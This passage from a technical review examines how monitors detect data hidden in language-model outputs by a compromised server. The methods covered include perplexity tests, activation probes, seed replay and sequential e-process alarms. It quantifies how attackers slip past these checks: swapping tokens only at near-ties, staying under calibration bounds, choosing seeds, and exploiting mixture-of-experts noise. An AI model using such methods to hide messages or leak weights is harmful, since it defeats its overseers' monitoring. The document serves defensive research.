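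The second theorem states that perplexity is at least 2^((n − 1)/n), which is 1.41 at one bit per token and approaches 2 as the payload grows. The paper concludes from this that perplexity can remain low at any hidden rate. But the theorem concerns how well the leaking model predicts the base model's top token, not the perplexity a monitor would measure by scoring the published text with the base model. The hidden rate cannot exceed the text's average surprisal, so a text with 10 hidden bits per token has a perplexity of at least 1,024 under the base model, and any perplexity filter would flag it.

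The argument is more convincing at low rates. With two groups, each often contains a reasonable next word. If the paper's example held at every position, the average divergence would need to be only 0.013 nats. Schemes that follow the model's probabilities exactly better support the general claim, because they need no divergence. It doesn't follow that fine-tuning can teach a model such a scheme.

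Averages also hide the positions where a leak of this kind is most visible. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and the most likely token in the other half of the vocabulary a probability of 0.01. When the payload requires a token from the other half, the divergence is at least 1.4 nats, and the text contains a token with a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Harmless fine-tuning should seldom make a model avoid the obvious word, so an institution with the base model could look for improbable tokens at low-entropy positions. Such tokens probably also account for the odd spellings that Meier and colleagues' annotators noticed.

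### Probes on internal activations

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* examines a model's activations instead of its outputs. Each model answered 1,000 prompts containing known secrets, and the paper used linear probes to try to recover the secrets from the model's activations. At the last layer, probes on most of the fine-tuned models recovered 95% to 100% of the bits, compared with about 60% for the base models. Mixing ordinary examples into the training barely weakened this signal. A second type of probe, which doesn't require the code, also recovered information about the secret. Both types need access to the model's activations, and both still depend on a reference, since the paper compares leaking models with untouched base models and not with harmlessly fine-tuned ones. However, there is no obvious reason why harmless training would make a random four-letter string easier to recover,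 so this comparison is probably safer than one based on output shifts. Westphal and colleagues later restored detection of the five models they had trained to evade such probes by using test prompts that followed a fixed sentence template and varied only in topic.

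## Replaying a response with its recorded random seed

If the owner of a compromised server records the random seed of every response, the owner has a stronger test than any of those above. The owner can use a trusted copy of the model to compute which token should have appeared at each position. Even a sender who follows the model's probabilities exactly has to replace some of these tokens to send a payload, and a replay can expose the replacements.

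Rinberg and colleagues developed seed replay in November 2025 as a defence against theft of a model's weights. In the same month, an overlapping team published *DiFR*, which uses the same idea, under the name Token-DiFR, to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises.

### How a seed prescribes each token

The first section described a sampling method that lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1. Some serving software works that way, but vLLM, the open-source program used in both papers, relies on the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise:

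g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

It then outputs the token with the highest z_i + T × g_i, where z_i is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. Because g_i is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

The table shows one draw for the four-token toy model at temperature 1, with the natural logarithms of the probabilities as scores.

| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Gap to the winner |
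|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (probability 1/2) | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 | 0.11 |
| Second (1/4) | −1.39 | 0.90 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Third (1/8) | −2.08 | −0.40 | −2.48 | 1.99 |
| Fourth (1/8) | −2.08 | 1.20 | −0.88 | 0.39 |

The second token is selected, although the first is twice as likely. The seed fixes all the noise values, so anyone with the seed and the same scores will select the same token.

Many tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the model gives them a probability close to 1. In *DiFR*'s experiments, a replay with the wrong seed matched 76% of tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, 79% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the right seed and the same hardware, the match rose to about 99% for the first two models and 99.9% for the third. The seed therefore determines almost all of the less predictable tokens, which are the ones a sender needs in order to hide a message.

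### Why honest runs still disagree

The remaining mismatches come from benign nondeterminism, which is caused by rounding and by changes in the order of additions. That order depends on the server's load, the type of graphics card and the software. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can also change which subnetworks process a token.

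The effect on the scores is usually very small. In the toy draw, the second token leads by 0.11, so an error of 0.01 doesn't change which token is chosen. If it led by 0.005, the same error could put the first token ahead. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured this on four models. Between honest runs, 10% to 40% of tokens differed where the two highest totals were closest, and fewer than 0.1% differed where they were furthest apart.

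A few near-ties over a long response are enough to produce different texts. *DiFR* cites a test in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs, although the model always chose its top token. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and merged the responses into a tree that branches wherever they diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and most of the others had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation, which suggests that much of the variation comes from a busy server and not from the sampling method.

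The hardware used for the replay matters too. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one graphics card (the A100) and the replay on another (the H200), the match rate in *DiFR* fell from 99.9% to 97%. With different serving software it fell to 95%. The gaps behind the winning token also grew. One token in 1,000 was more than 0.01 behind on matching hardware, and one in 1,000 was more than 4 behind on the other card. A verifier that tolerates gaps this large gives a sender much more room to hide a message.

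Software that always performs additions in the same order can remove most benign nondeterminism on fixed hardware. The verifier could then require an exact match at every position. But large services often mix hardware and software, so both papers assume some tolerance is necessary.

### Scoring a whole response in one pass

The verifier feeds the prompt and the server's finished response to the trusted model together. In a single pass, called prefill, the model computes its scores for the next token at every position, given the server's text up to that point. The verifier then adds the noise from the recorded seed to these scores and finds the prescribed token at each position. If the verifier generated its own response instead, it could not compare the two responses reliably after the first mismatch, because every later token depends on the text before it.

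Token-DiFR measures the gap between the prescribed token's total and the total of the token the server returned. The gap is zero when the two tokens match. If the sampling settings should have excluded the returned token, the verifier treats the gap as infinite but replaces it with a fixed maximum so that a few extreme values do not dominate the average.

Rinberg and colleagues convert the gap into an estimated likelihood that rounding could have produced the returned token. In the form that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use, the score is

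score = ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

Here Δ is the gap, σ is the assumed size of the rounding errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A matching token scores ln(1/2), or about −0.69. With σ = 1 and a threshold of −5, the verifier accepts any token within about 3.5 of the winner. That margin is far larger than typical rounding error and would include all four tokens in the toy draw. With real models, fewer tokens are possible at most positions, partly because the server drops unlikely ones. For example, if the server keeps only the top 95% of the probability and one token has more than that, it drops all the others.

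For software that samples from the line between 0 and 1, the verifier instead places a narrow bell curve around the random number. It scores each token by how much of the curve falls on that token's stretch of the line, so only tokens at or near the random number are plausible.

Replaying a response with its seed can detect changes that a perplexity test misses. *DiFR* tested a model with 4-bit weights, lowering its temperature until its average surprisal matched the original model's. A detector based on average surprisal did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, detected the change reliably.

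Another experiment tested something close to a hidden message, a simulated bug that ignored the model's scores in 1% of positions and picked one of the top 2 or top 32 tokens at random. A payload that made those picks would have carried 0.01 or 0.05 bits per token. Averaging the gaps revealed both versions on Llama-3.1-8B but missed the top-2 version on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the innocent text came from several hardware setups. A score that counted only the largest gaps separated that version perfectly from innocent text in batches of 10,000 tokens, or about 20 long responses.

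Checking a model's internal activations is no substitute for replaying the response with its recorded seed, because a compromised server could choose any text and then compute the correct activations for it.

### What the company has to trust

The replay proves little if the attacker can also tamper with the records or the verifier. Rinberg and colleagues set out these conditions:

- The verification server runs the intended code, and the attacker does not control it.
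- The logs contain every prompt, response and seed exactly as sent, and nobody can alter them later.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which responses the company will replay.
- The verification server does not itself give the attacker a way to send out the weights.
- A trusted source generates the seeds, and the attacker cannot choose them or retry until a useful one appears.
- There is no other way out, such as the timing of responses, and every outgoing message answers an incoming one.

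The first four are ordinary security engineering, though not easy. The verification server can be slow and simple, and it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so it is easier to isolate than the servers that answer customers. The company can also sign and hash each log entry so that later changes can be detected.

If the server could pick its own seeds, the scheme that hides 32 bits in the choice of seed would pass every replay, because each token would be exactly the one the seed prescribes. The hidden message would amount to 0.064 bits per token in a 500-token response. The paper's main text allows an outside accomplice to set the seed through the API, which contradicts the appendix's requirement that the adversary have no influence over it.

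The verifier also has to reproduce the server's sampling method exactly. Even a small difference in when the software draws its next random number means the verifier's numbers no longer match the server's. Neither paper tests speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. *DiFR* outlines how to replay one version of it, using the server's record of how it arrived at each token. An attacker who had compromised the server would write those records, and could gain further choices to exploit.

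### The cost of checking and how much to check

Prefill processes all positions in parallel, while normal generation produces one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second on the same hardware when contexts are short, and more when they are long. Checking a token therefore takes roughly a fifth to a third of the computing time of generating it. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would require less trust, but *DiFR* cites a proving time of about 800 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-weight model.

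The company can reduce the cost further by replaying a random sample. If a fraction f of responses carries a payload, the probability of drawing at least one in n replays is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A monitor may need many such responses, because the evidence in each can be weak. The next table assumes that 1% of responses carry a payload and that the company wants 99% confidence. The first two sample sizes come from Rinberg and colleagues, and the third follows from the same binomial calculation. The last column uses their example of 500 million messages a day, which is a terabyte of text at 2 kilobytes per message.

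| Payload-carrying responses wanted | Responses to replay | Share of one day's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 12,460 | 0.0025% |
| 1,000 | about 108,000 | 0.02% |

The required sample hardly depends on the total traffic, so a larger service can replay a smaller fraction of its responses. But the amount of payload that escapes while the sample is being collected depends on that fraction. If the company replays one response in 1,000, then by the time it has sampled 100 with a payload, about 100,000 such responses have gone out. Even if each of their 500 tokens carried 16 bits, the total would be about 100 megabytes, or 0.01% of a 1-terabyte model.

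Replaying a random one in a thousand responses gives almost no protection against the leak of a small secret. A sender who puts a password into a single response has a 99.9% chance that nobody will replay it. Sampling is better suited to detecting the theft of model weights, which takes a very large number of responses.

### How much an accepted token can carry

A sender who wants to avoid detection can return only tokens that the verifier would accept. If the verifier accepts two tokens at some position, the sender has two choices there and can convey at most one bit. In general, if A_t is the set of accepted tokens at position t, then

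hidden bits at position t ≤ log₂ |A_t|

where |A_t| is the number of tokens in the set. In the toy draw, a verifier that accepts gaps up to 0.2 allows two tokens, or 1 bit. If it accepts gaps up to 0.5, it allows three tokens, or 1.58 bits. When only the prescribed token is acceptable, the position carries nothing.

Adding these limits over a response gives its total capacity. If one position in 50 allows two tokens and all others allow one, the average is 0.02 bits per token. The bound holds however the sender encodes the payload, so it is more robust than a test for known hiding methods.

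The measured average is less certain, because Rinberg and colleagues count the accepted tokens along innocent responses. Each substitution changes the text that follows, so a sender could steer towards passages with more near-ties. The company could reduce this freedom by having the server break near-ties with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, so that the verifier could reject tokens it now has to accept.

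### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

The likelihood score has a weakness on real models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score, the same score as many very unlikely tokens. The verifier would have to either accept almost the whole vocabulary at those positions or falsely flag at least one token in 1,000.

Rinberg and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, the token's rank among the model's candidates before any random noise is applied. They set a limit R on this rank and use it to sort tokens into three classes.

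| Class | Condition | Most bits the token can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Score at or above the threshold | log₂ of the number of accepted tokens |
| Suspicious | Score below the threshold, rank within R | log₂ R |
| Dangerous | Score below the threshold, rank outside R | log₂ of the vocabulary size |

With R = 8, a suspicious token carries at most 3 bits. In innocent text, only dangerous tokens count as false positives. This lowers the false-positive rate without letting the sender choose from the whole vocabulary.

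But the capacity calculation weights suspicious tokens by how often they occur in innocent text, and an attacker has no reason to use them that rarely. The main results include only settings where suspicious tokens make up less than 0.5% of tokens, so at 3 bits each they add at most 0.015 bits per token to the average. Yet a sender who used only the model's top eight tokens could convey up to 3 bits at every position without producing a dangerous token. A perplexity filter would catch someone who did this everywhere, but a sender who did it less often could pass both checks. The stated limit therefore holds only if the company also monitors how often suspicious tokens occur.

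Because of this gap, the classifier in the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues missed the attacker who lacked the seed. That attacker hid an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, above the limit of about 0.08 bits that Rinberg and colleagues' main result implies.

### Results on 500 prompts

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, the larger being Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per response. The server sampled each token at temperature 1 from the most likely candidates, limited to 50 tokens (top-k) and 95% of the probability (top-p).

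They varied the thresholds and plotted the information an attacker could still extract against the false-positive rate. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report less than 0.5% extractable information and a slowdown of more than 200 times. In a smaller test with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, the method did slightly worse on longer prompts.

The 0.5% is a share of the most that a token could carry if the sender could pick any token in the vocabulary. According to the paper, this maximum is about 16 bits, so 0.5% is about 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 500-token response. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, repeated the measurement on 150 ordinary prompts and found 0.119 bits per token and a 146-fold slowdown for a Qwen3 model of the same size. The product of these two figures is about 17 bits, which supports the 16-bit maximum, although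 the slowdown is smaller than the original. In the same August 2026 study, the slowdown fell to between 60-fold and 118-fold across six models when the adversary also chose the prompts.

At 0.08 bits per token, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take about 400 days. In the example in the paper's introduction, monitoring lengthens the theft from one day to more than 200. That example assumes that, without monitoring, every byte of text carries a full byte of the model. But a token is about 4 bytes of text and can carry at most about 2 bytes of the model, so the unmonitored theft would take two days. The paper's discussion starts from two days and arrives at more than a year with monitoring.

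The slowdown also depends on what the attacker would otherwise do. Sending 16 bits per token means choosing tokens at random, which produces gibberish that even the simplest perplexity test would catch. A fairer comparison is with a sender who follows the model's probabilities and so evades every test of the text alone. In *DiFR*, which uses the same sampling settings but different prompts, honest text from Qwen3-30B-A3B averages 0.27 nats of surprisal per token, or 0.39 bits. At that rate, the theft would take about 82 days. Seed replay lengthens it to 400 days, a slowdown of about five times instead of 200.

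The 0.08 bits are an upper limit, and a working attack may achieve less. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built one that had access to the seed and swapped tokens only when they were very nearly tied. It hid between 0.007 and 0.047 bits per token, depending on the model and the largest gap at which it swapped tokens.

### Three theorems and two problems

Rinberg and colleagues also prove theorems that limit how much better than guessing an attacker can do in a formal game. The compromised server receives n random bits, which stand for the model's weights, and has to hide them in a response. An accomplice outside must recover all n bits from the response, and the attacker loses if the monitor flags it.

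Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the server and accomplice both know the seed. The monitor accepts a response of ℓ tokens only if an honest run with that seed would produce it with probability at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) responses can be that likely. The attacker can choose among at most that many messages, so the hidden rate is at most τ bits per token.

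This half of the theorem is sound, but it also contains a limit on the false-positive rate that is useless in practice. With V for the vocabulary size, that limit is

V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ)

The formula for the false-positive rate adds up the probability of every possible response as though each were just below the threshold. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁶ tokens and a threshold τ of 1 bit, it gives 32,768 for a single token, which is uninformative because a rate can never exceed 1. The result drops below 1 only when τ is above 16 bits, at which point the monitor permits as much hidden data as the vocabulary can carry. The company therefore has to measure its false-positive rate on innocent traffic instead.

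The other two theorems assume that the accomplice does not know the seed. They use a simplified model in which a share p of positions allows q tokens and every other position allows only one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments.

Theorem 5.3 then limits the hidden rate to

(p + δ) × log₂ q

where δ is a small margin for luck. With these values, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token. The random number for each token has to depend on the tokens before it, and the attacker must not have time to search through many alternative responses. The seed must also contain more bits than the response could carry, which means more than 8,000 bits for 500 tokens.

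Theorem 5.2 adds a stricter condition and should give a stronger limit. A trusted system releases the randomness for the next token only after the server has committed to the current one, so the attacker cannot look ahead. The printed formula is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log₂(q − 1)

where h(x) is the entropy in bits of a choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. For p = 0.02 and q = 2 it gives 1 − 0.14, or about 0.86 bits per token. That is more than 40 times weaker than the limit it is meant to improve.

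The high result probably comes from a wrong error rate. The formula describes a noisy channel that changes each symbol with a certain probability. The proof sets this probability to 0.98, the share of positions where the sender has no choice. But at those positions, the prescribed token matches the one the sender wanted about half the time by chance, so the correct error rate is 0.49. An error rate of 0.98 gives a high result because the receiver can flip every bit back, which makes the channel nearly as good as a perfect one.

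With an error rate of 0.49, the limit is about 0.0003 bits per token. The theft in the earlier example would then take roughly 300 years, so the stricter design may be more useful than the printed theorem suggests. This estimate still depends on the simplified model, and Rinberg and colleagues caution that an attacker might find prompts with more open positions, or positions that are not independent.

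### From tokens to responses

The paper gives two conflicting false-positive rates, 10⁻² and 10⁻² per cent. The smaller rate (one token in 10,000) is probably the intended one, because the plots show the rate in per cent.

The difference matters to anyone who has to act on whole responses. If a monitor falsely flags each token with probability a, independently of the others, it flags an innocent response of n tokens with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

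| False-positive rate per token | Innocent 500-token responses flagged |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99.3% |
| 10⁻³ | 39% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% |

Even at 10⁻⁴, a company that replayed 108,000 such responses a day would have to deal with about 5,300 false alarms.

Independence is only an approximation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues report enough detail to test the approximation on benign mismatches, which are far more common than dangerous tokens.

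| Model | Tokens that differ | Average tokens per response | Responses with a difference, if independent | Responses with a difference, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 209 | 57% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 447 | 91% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 279 | 99% | 75% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 318 | over 99% | 87% |

The calculation overestimates the share of affected responses for all four models because responses vary in length, and some contain many mismatches while others have none. If false flags cluster in the same way, the 4.9% estimate is somewhat too high, but probably not by enough to make single flags usable as alarms.

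A monitor that reacts to single tokens needs a false-flag rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per token to flag only one innocent response in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take about 15 million innocent tokens without a false flag, 60 times as many as the experiment could have produced for each model.

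## Adding up weak evidence across many responses

A monitor can combine evidence from many responses when a single flag is too weak to act on. If a payload makes a small irregularity occur in 30% of responses instead of 10%, one response is very weak evidence, but a few dozen can be convincing. The monitor has to combine them without letting false alarms build up.

### Pooled steganalysis

Andrew Ker posed this problem for digital images in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006). Ker imagined investigators who seize a computer containing thousands of pictures. Their detector makes mistakes, so testing each picture separately would produce many false positives even on an innocent person's computer. In pooled steganalysis, the investigators combine the scores of all the pictures into one verdict on the whole collection.

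Ker's detector estimated how much of each picture's capacity held hidden data, with random errors on both sides of the true value. Ker compared three ways to pool these estimates:

- counting how many are above zero
- averaging them
- a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the estimates fit a mixture of innocent and payload-carrying pictures with how well they fit innocent pictures alone

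The sender's best strategy depends on the detector's rule. If the detector counts positive estimates, the sender should fill a few pictures completely, because a very high estimate counts no more than a slightly positive one. If the detector averages the estimates, spreading the payload out makes no difference, because the average depends only on the total payload. Against the likelihood ratio test, the sender should spread a very small payload thinly but concentrate a larger one. Four years later, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) still listed good pooling strategies among the field's unknowns.

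In experiments on 14,000 photographs, pooling worked well once the collection was large enough. With a payload of 0.1% of total capacity, it had no power on 100 pictures and little on 1,000, but reliability then rose quickly as the collection grew.

Pooling also adds up any systematic error in the detector. On the main collection, the average estimate for innocent pictures was off by only 0.02% of capacity. On some other kinds of picture it was off by 0.5% or more, enough to cause many false positives in the pooled tests, because a constant error looks exactly like a small payload spread evenly over every picture. Calibrating the detector on pictures from the right source removes the problem, but the investigators have to know the source.

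### The square root law

Ker found that, for a fixed risk of detection, the total payload can grow only as the square root of the number of pictures, provided the detector's errors have finite variance. This result is called the square root law. With the more extreme errors in the photograph experiments, the payload that escapes the averaging rule grows somewhat faster, as roughly the 0.62 power of the number of pictures. The security researcher Ross Anderson had suspected something similar to the square root law in 1996, when he wrote that the safe rate "might even tend to zero" as the monitor sees more text.

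Filler, in a doctoral dissertation on hiding data in images, gives a short proof for the simplest case. The sender replaces a small fraction β of n independent items with items drawn from a slightly wrong distribution. The KL divergence between innocent and payload-carrying data is then approximately

KL ≈ c × n × β²

where c depends on how wrong the replacement distribution is. To keep the divergence constant as n grows, the sender has to shrink β in proportion to 1/√n. The payload is proportional to n × β, so it grows as √n. If β shrinks more slowly than that, a monitor that simply counts items can eventually make both error rates as small as it likes. The payload shifts the expected count in proportion to n, while chance variation in the count grows only as √n.

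In the four-token toy model, suppose a shared key picks a fraction β of the positions. The sender fills those positions with all four tokens equally often, encoding 2 bits in each, and samples the rest normally. The divergence is about 0.19 × β² nats per token. A payload of 100 bits in 10,000 tokens uses 50 positions, so β is 0.5% and the total divergence is 0.047 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no monitor's detection rate can then exceed its false-positive rate by more than about 15 percentage points. The table shows how the payload grows if the sender accepts no more than that risk.

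| Tokens | Payload at the same risk | Hidden rate, bits per token | Total divergence if the rate stayed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 bits | 0.01 | 0.047 nats |
| 1 million | 1,000 bits | 0.001 | 4.7 nats |
| 100 million | 10,000 bits | 0.0001 | 470 nats |

At this level of risk, the payload in bits is the square root of the number of tokens. A 100-bit password fits into 20 responses of 500 tokens. A 1-terabyte model would need about 6 × 10²⁵ tokens, or roughly 700 billion years of traffic at 1,000 gigabytes a day. The law makes bulk theft by an imperfect scheme infeasible, at least against a monitor that pools all the traffic and knows its exact cover distribution, but it does very little to protect small secrets. It also means that a rate of hidden bits per token is safe only for a stated amount of text, and Ker warns against relying on such rates.

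*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three methods of hiding messages in images against four detectors and found that the results closely matched the theory. In one set of results that Filler reprints, the payload that produced a fixed detection error grew as about the 0.53 power of image size, while the law predicts 0.5.

### When the law applies

Filler, Ker and Jessica Fridrich extended the proof to items that depend on the item before them, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009). Their proof assumes that the sender changes each item independently and that the scheme is imperfect, meaning that it alters the cover distribution. Language-model text does not fit the proof exactly because each token can depend on all the tokens before it. Ker conjectured that the law also holds for sources in which this dependence fades exponentially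 with distance.

The payload can grow faster, in proportion to √n × log n, if the sender also conveys information through the choice of which items to change, but this still grows more slowly than n. The law also holds only if the secret key grows at least in proportion to the payload. If the key grows more slowly, the monitor can eventually detect payloads that the law would otherwise allow. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises some caution about the law because other models of hidden communication allow the payload to grow in proportion to n. It attributes the difference to a disagreement over which hiding schemes are realistic.

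The law does not apply to exact schemes because their divergence is zero for any amount of text. Their payload can grow in proportion to the text, up to the text's entropy. The 2009 paper describes such schemes as unlikely for complex material like photographs, since neither sender nor monitor knows the true distribution of photographs. An attacker on a compromised server knows the distribution of the text, because the model on that server defines it. This attacker can therefore use an exact scheme, which pooling the text alone cannot detect. The company can still replay responses with their recorded seeds and add up the mismatches.

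### Turning mismatches into response events

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published a monitor of this kind in October 2026. It starts from the mismatches that seed replay finds. A single mismatch is weak evidence, because innocent responses contained between 0.8 and 5.5 mismatches on average, depending on the model. But innocent mismatches occur mostly where two tokens were nearly tied, so the monitor also records how far the prescribed token led the runner-up.

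For each model, the monitor tracks seven events. The first occurs when a response contains any mismatch. Each of the other six occurs when a response contains a mismatch where the lead was at least a certain size, ranging from 0.04 to 2.29 for Llama-3.2-3B. A mismatch at a lead of 0.01 triggers only the first event, while one at a lead of 2.5 triggers all seven. The monitor records only whether each event occurred in a response, so the method works even if mismatches cluster within a response.

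The monitor then needs to know how often innocent responses trigger each event. The researchers used 125 innocent responses per model to choose the lead sizes and another 125 to count events. The observed fraction could be too low by luck, so they replaced it with a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. If k of n calibration responses trigger an event, the bound is the rate q at which k or fewer would occur with only a small probability η:

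Σ (n choose r) × q^r × (1 − q)^(n − r) = η, summed over r = 0 to k

They set η to 0.005/7, or about 0.07%, so all seven bounds hold simultaneously with at least 99.5% probability. With only 125 responses, the bounds are far above the observed rates.

| Calibration responses with the event | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 125 | 0% | 5.6% |
| 3 of 125 | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| 50 of 125 | 40% | about 55% |

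### Multiplying the evidence

Each event has its own running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, q is the upper bound from calibration, and λ is a bet that the monitor fixes before it sees the response.

Suppose q is 10% and the bet is 2. An event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and a response without one multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If innocent traffic triggers the event exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If a payload raises the event rate to 30%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by

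0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153

per response. The alarm threshold is 200, and ln 200 is 5.3, so the evidence reaches it after about 35 responses.

The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and is never expected to increase has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most the same chance of ever holding 200 coins. The monitor can therefore check after every response indefinitely, with a total false-alarm probability of at most 0.5%. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that calibration set a bound too low brings the total to at most 1%. By comparison, an independent daily test with a 1% false-positive rate would have a 63% chance of raising a false alarm within 100 days.

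Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. The final score is the average of the seven totals, so the researchers do not have to guess which event an attacker will trigger. Averaging slows detection only a little. If evidence builds up for only one event, that event's total has to reach about 1,400 instead of 200, which takes about 47 responses in the example instead of 35.

The monitor sets its bet λ to (r − q) / (q × (1 − q)), where r is the event rate estimated from earlier responses and q is the bound. This bet makes evidence grow fastest if the estimate is right. With a rate of 30% and a bound of 10%, λ is 2.2. The bet is zero if the estimated rate is below the bound, and it is capped at 0.5/q so that no single response can reduce the evidence by more than half. A poor estimate slows detection but does not weaken the guarantee.

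Small excesses take much longer to detect. The next table uses the same 10% bound, a single event and the best fixed bet for each rate.

| Event rate under attack | Responses until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 10 |
| 30% | about 35 |
| 20% | about 120 |
| 15% | about 430 |
| 12% | about 2,500 |
| 10% or less | no tendency to reach it |

Near the bound, halving the excess roughly quadruples the wait, as the square root law predicts. But the law doesn't help the monitor if the sender keeps every event rate under its bound. The sender can then keep sending hidden data at a constant rate for as long as the traffic lasts.

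### Results on four models

The test prompts were 250 real chatbot conversations, with responses of up to 512 tokens. The first attacker could see the model's probabilities but not the seed. The company would have to keep the attacker from accessing the seed's random numbers, for instance by running the sampler on a separate machine. The hidden rates in the table are idealised estimates. The last column is the product of the hidden rate, the average response length and the median number of responses before the alarm.

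| Model | Hidden bits per token | Median responses to alarm | Hidden bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | about 130 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | about 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | about 740 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | about 470 |

The monitor flagged every attacked stream and no innocent ones, but the 130 to 740 bits that got out are enough for a password or a short key. The counts include only replayed responses, so more data gets out if the company replays only a sample.

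The second attacker knew the seed and swapped tokens only at near-ties, where mismatches also occur without an attack. The researchers tested this attacker at three levels of caution. The table gives the rate of hidden data in bits per token and the share of streams that the monitor flagged within 250 responses.

| Model | Most cautious | Middle | Least cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
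| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 5.6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

On Qwen3-32B, the median alarm came after 85 responses when the attacker sent 0.026 bits per token, and after 30 responses at 0.047. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker sent about 2,100 bits over 250 responses at 0.030 bits per token without triggering an alarm. That model and OLMoE both use a mixture-of-experts design. In runs without hidden messages, they produced three to four times as many mismatches per token as the other two models, including more where the prescribed token had a clear lead. The researchers suspect that the mixture-of-experts design causes this, but they note that four models are too few to establish it.

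Both attacks also need an accomplice who receives the model's probabilities for its top tokens along with the text. Some commercial interfaces don't provide these probabilities, which would stop the attacks in this form, but an attacker could switch to a slower code that the accomplice can read from the text alone.

The per-token rule, which raises the alarm at the first dangerous token, gave false alarms on 98.4% to 100% of innocent streams. The lower figure, for Llama-3.2-3B, is what one would expect if only about four of the 250 innocent responses contained such a token. If each of those four contained just one, the rate would be about one token in 13,000, close to the one in 10,000 that Rinberg and colleagues probably intended. The token classifier therefore seems to work about as they reported, and the false alarms come from raising the alarm after a single dangerous token.

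The e-process raised no false alarms in 1,000 streams per model, but this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would provide, because all of them are random reshufflings of the same 250 responses. On the unshuffled streams, the highest innocent score was 1.16, far below 200. The mathematical guarantee is stronger support, but it depends on the calibration.

### Calibration and changing traffic

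The guarantee covers only traffic like that used for calibration, with the same mix of prompts, model, hardware and serving software. If a software update raised the innocent event rate from 5% to 20% while the bound stayed at 10%, the monitor would probably raise a false alarm after about 120 responses. The biased detector in Ker's work on photographs had the same problem, because its small constant error looked like a payload. The company would have to recalibrate after every such change, and only while it was sure that nobody had compromised the server. Otherwise, it would accept the attacker's mismatches as normal.

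In the experiments, the server handled one request at a time. A busy server varies more, so its innocent mismatch rates and bounds would probably be higher, and cautious attackers would be harder to catch.

The small calibration sets also make infrequent messages hard to detect. An event that never occurred in 125 innocent responses still gets a bound of 5.6%, so a sender could trigger it in one response in 20 without building up evidence. Each response counts only once per event, however many mismatches it contains, so the monitor, like Ker's counting rule, is weak against a payload concentrated in a few items. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put a payload in every response of their attacked streams, so their results do not cover payloads sent in only some responses. A larger calibration set would lower the bound for an event that never occurred to 0.6% with 1,250 innocent responses and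 0.06% with 12,500.

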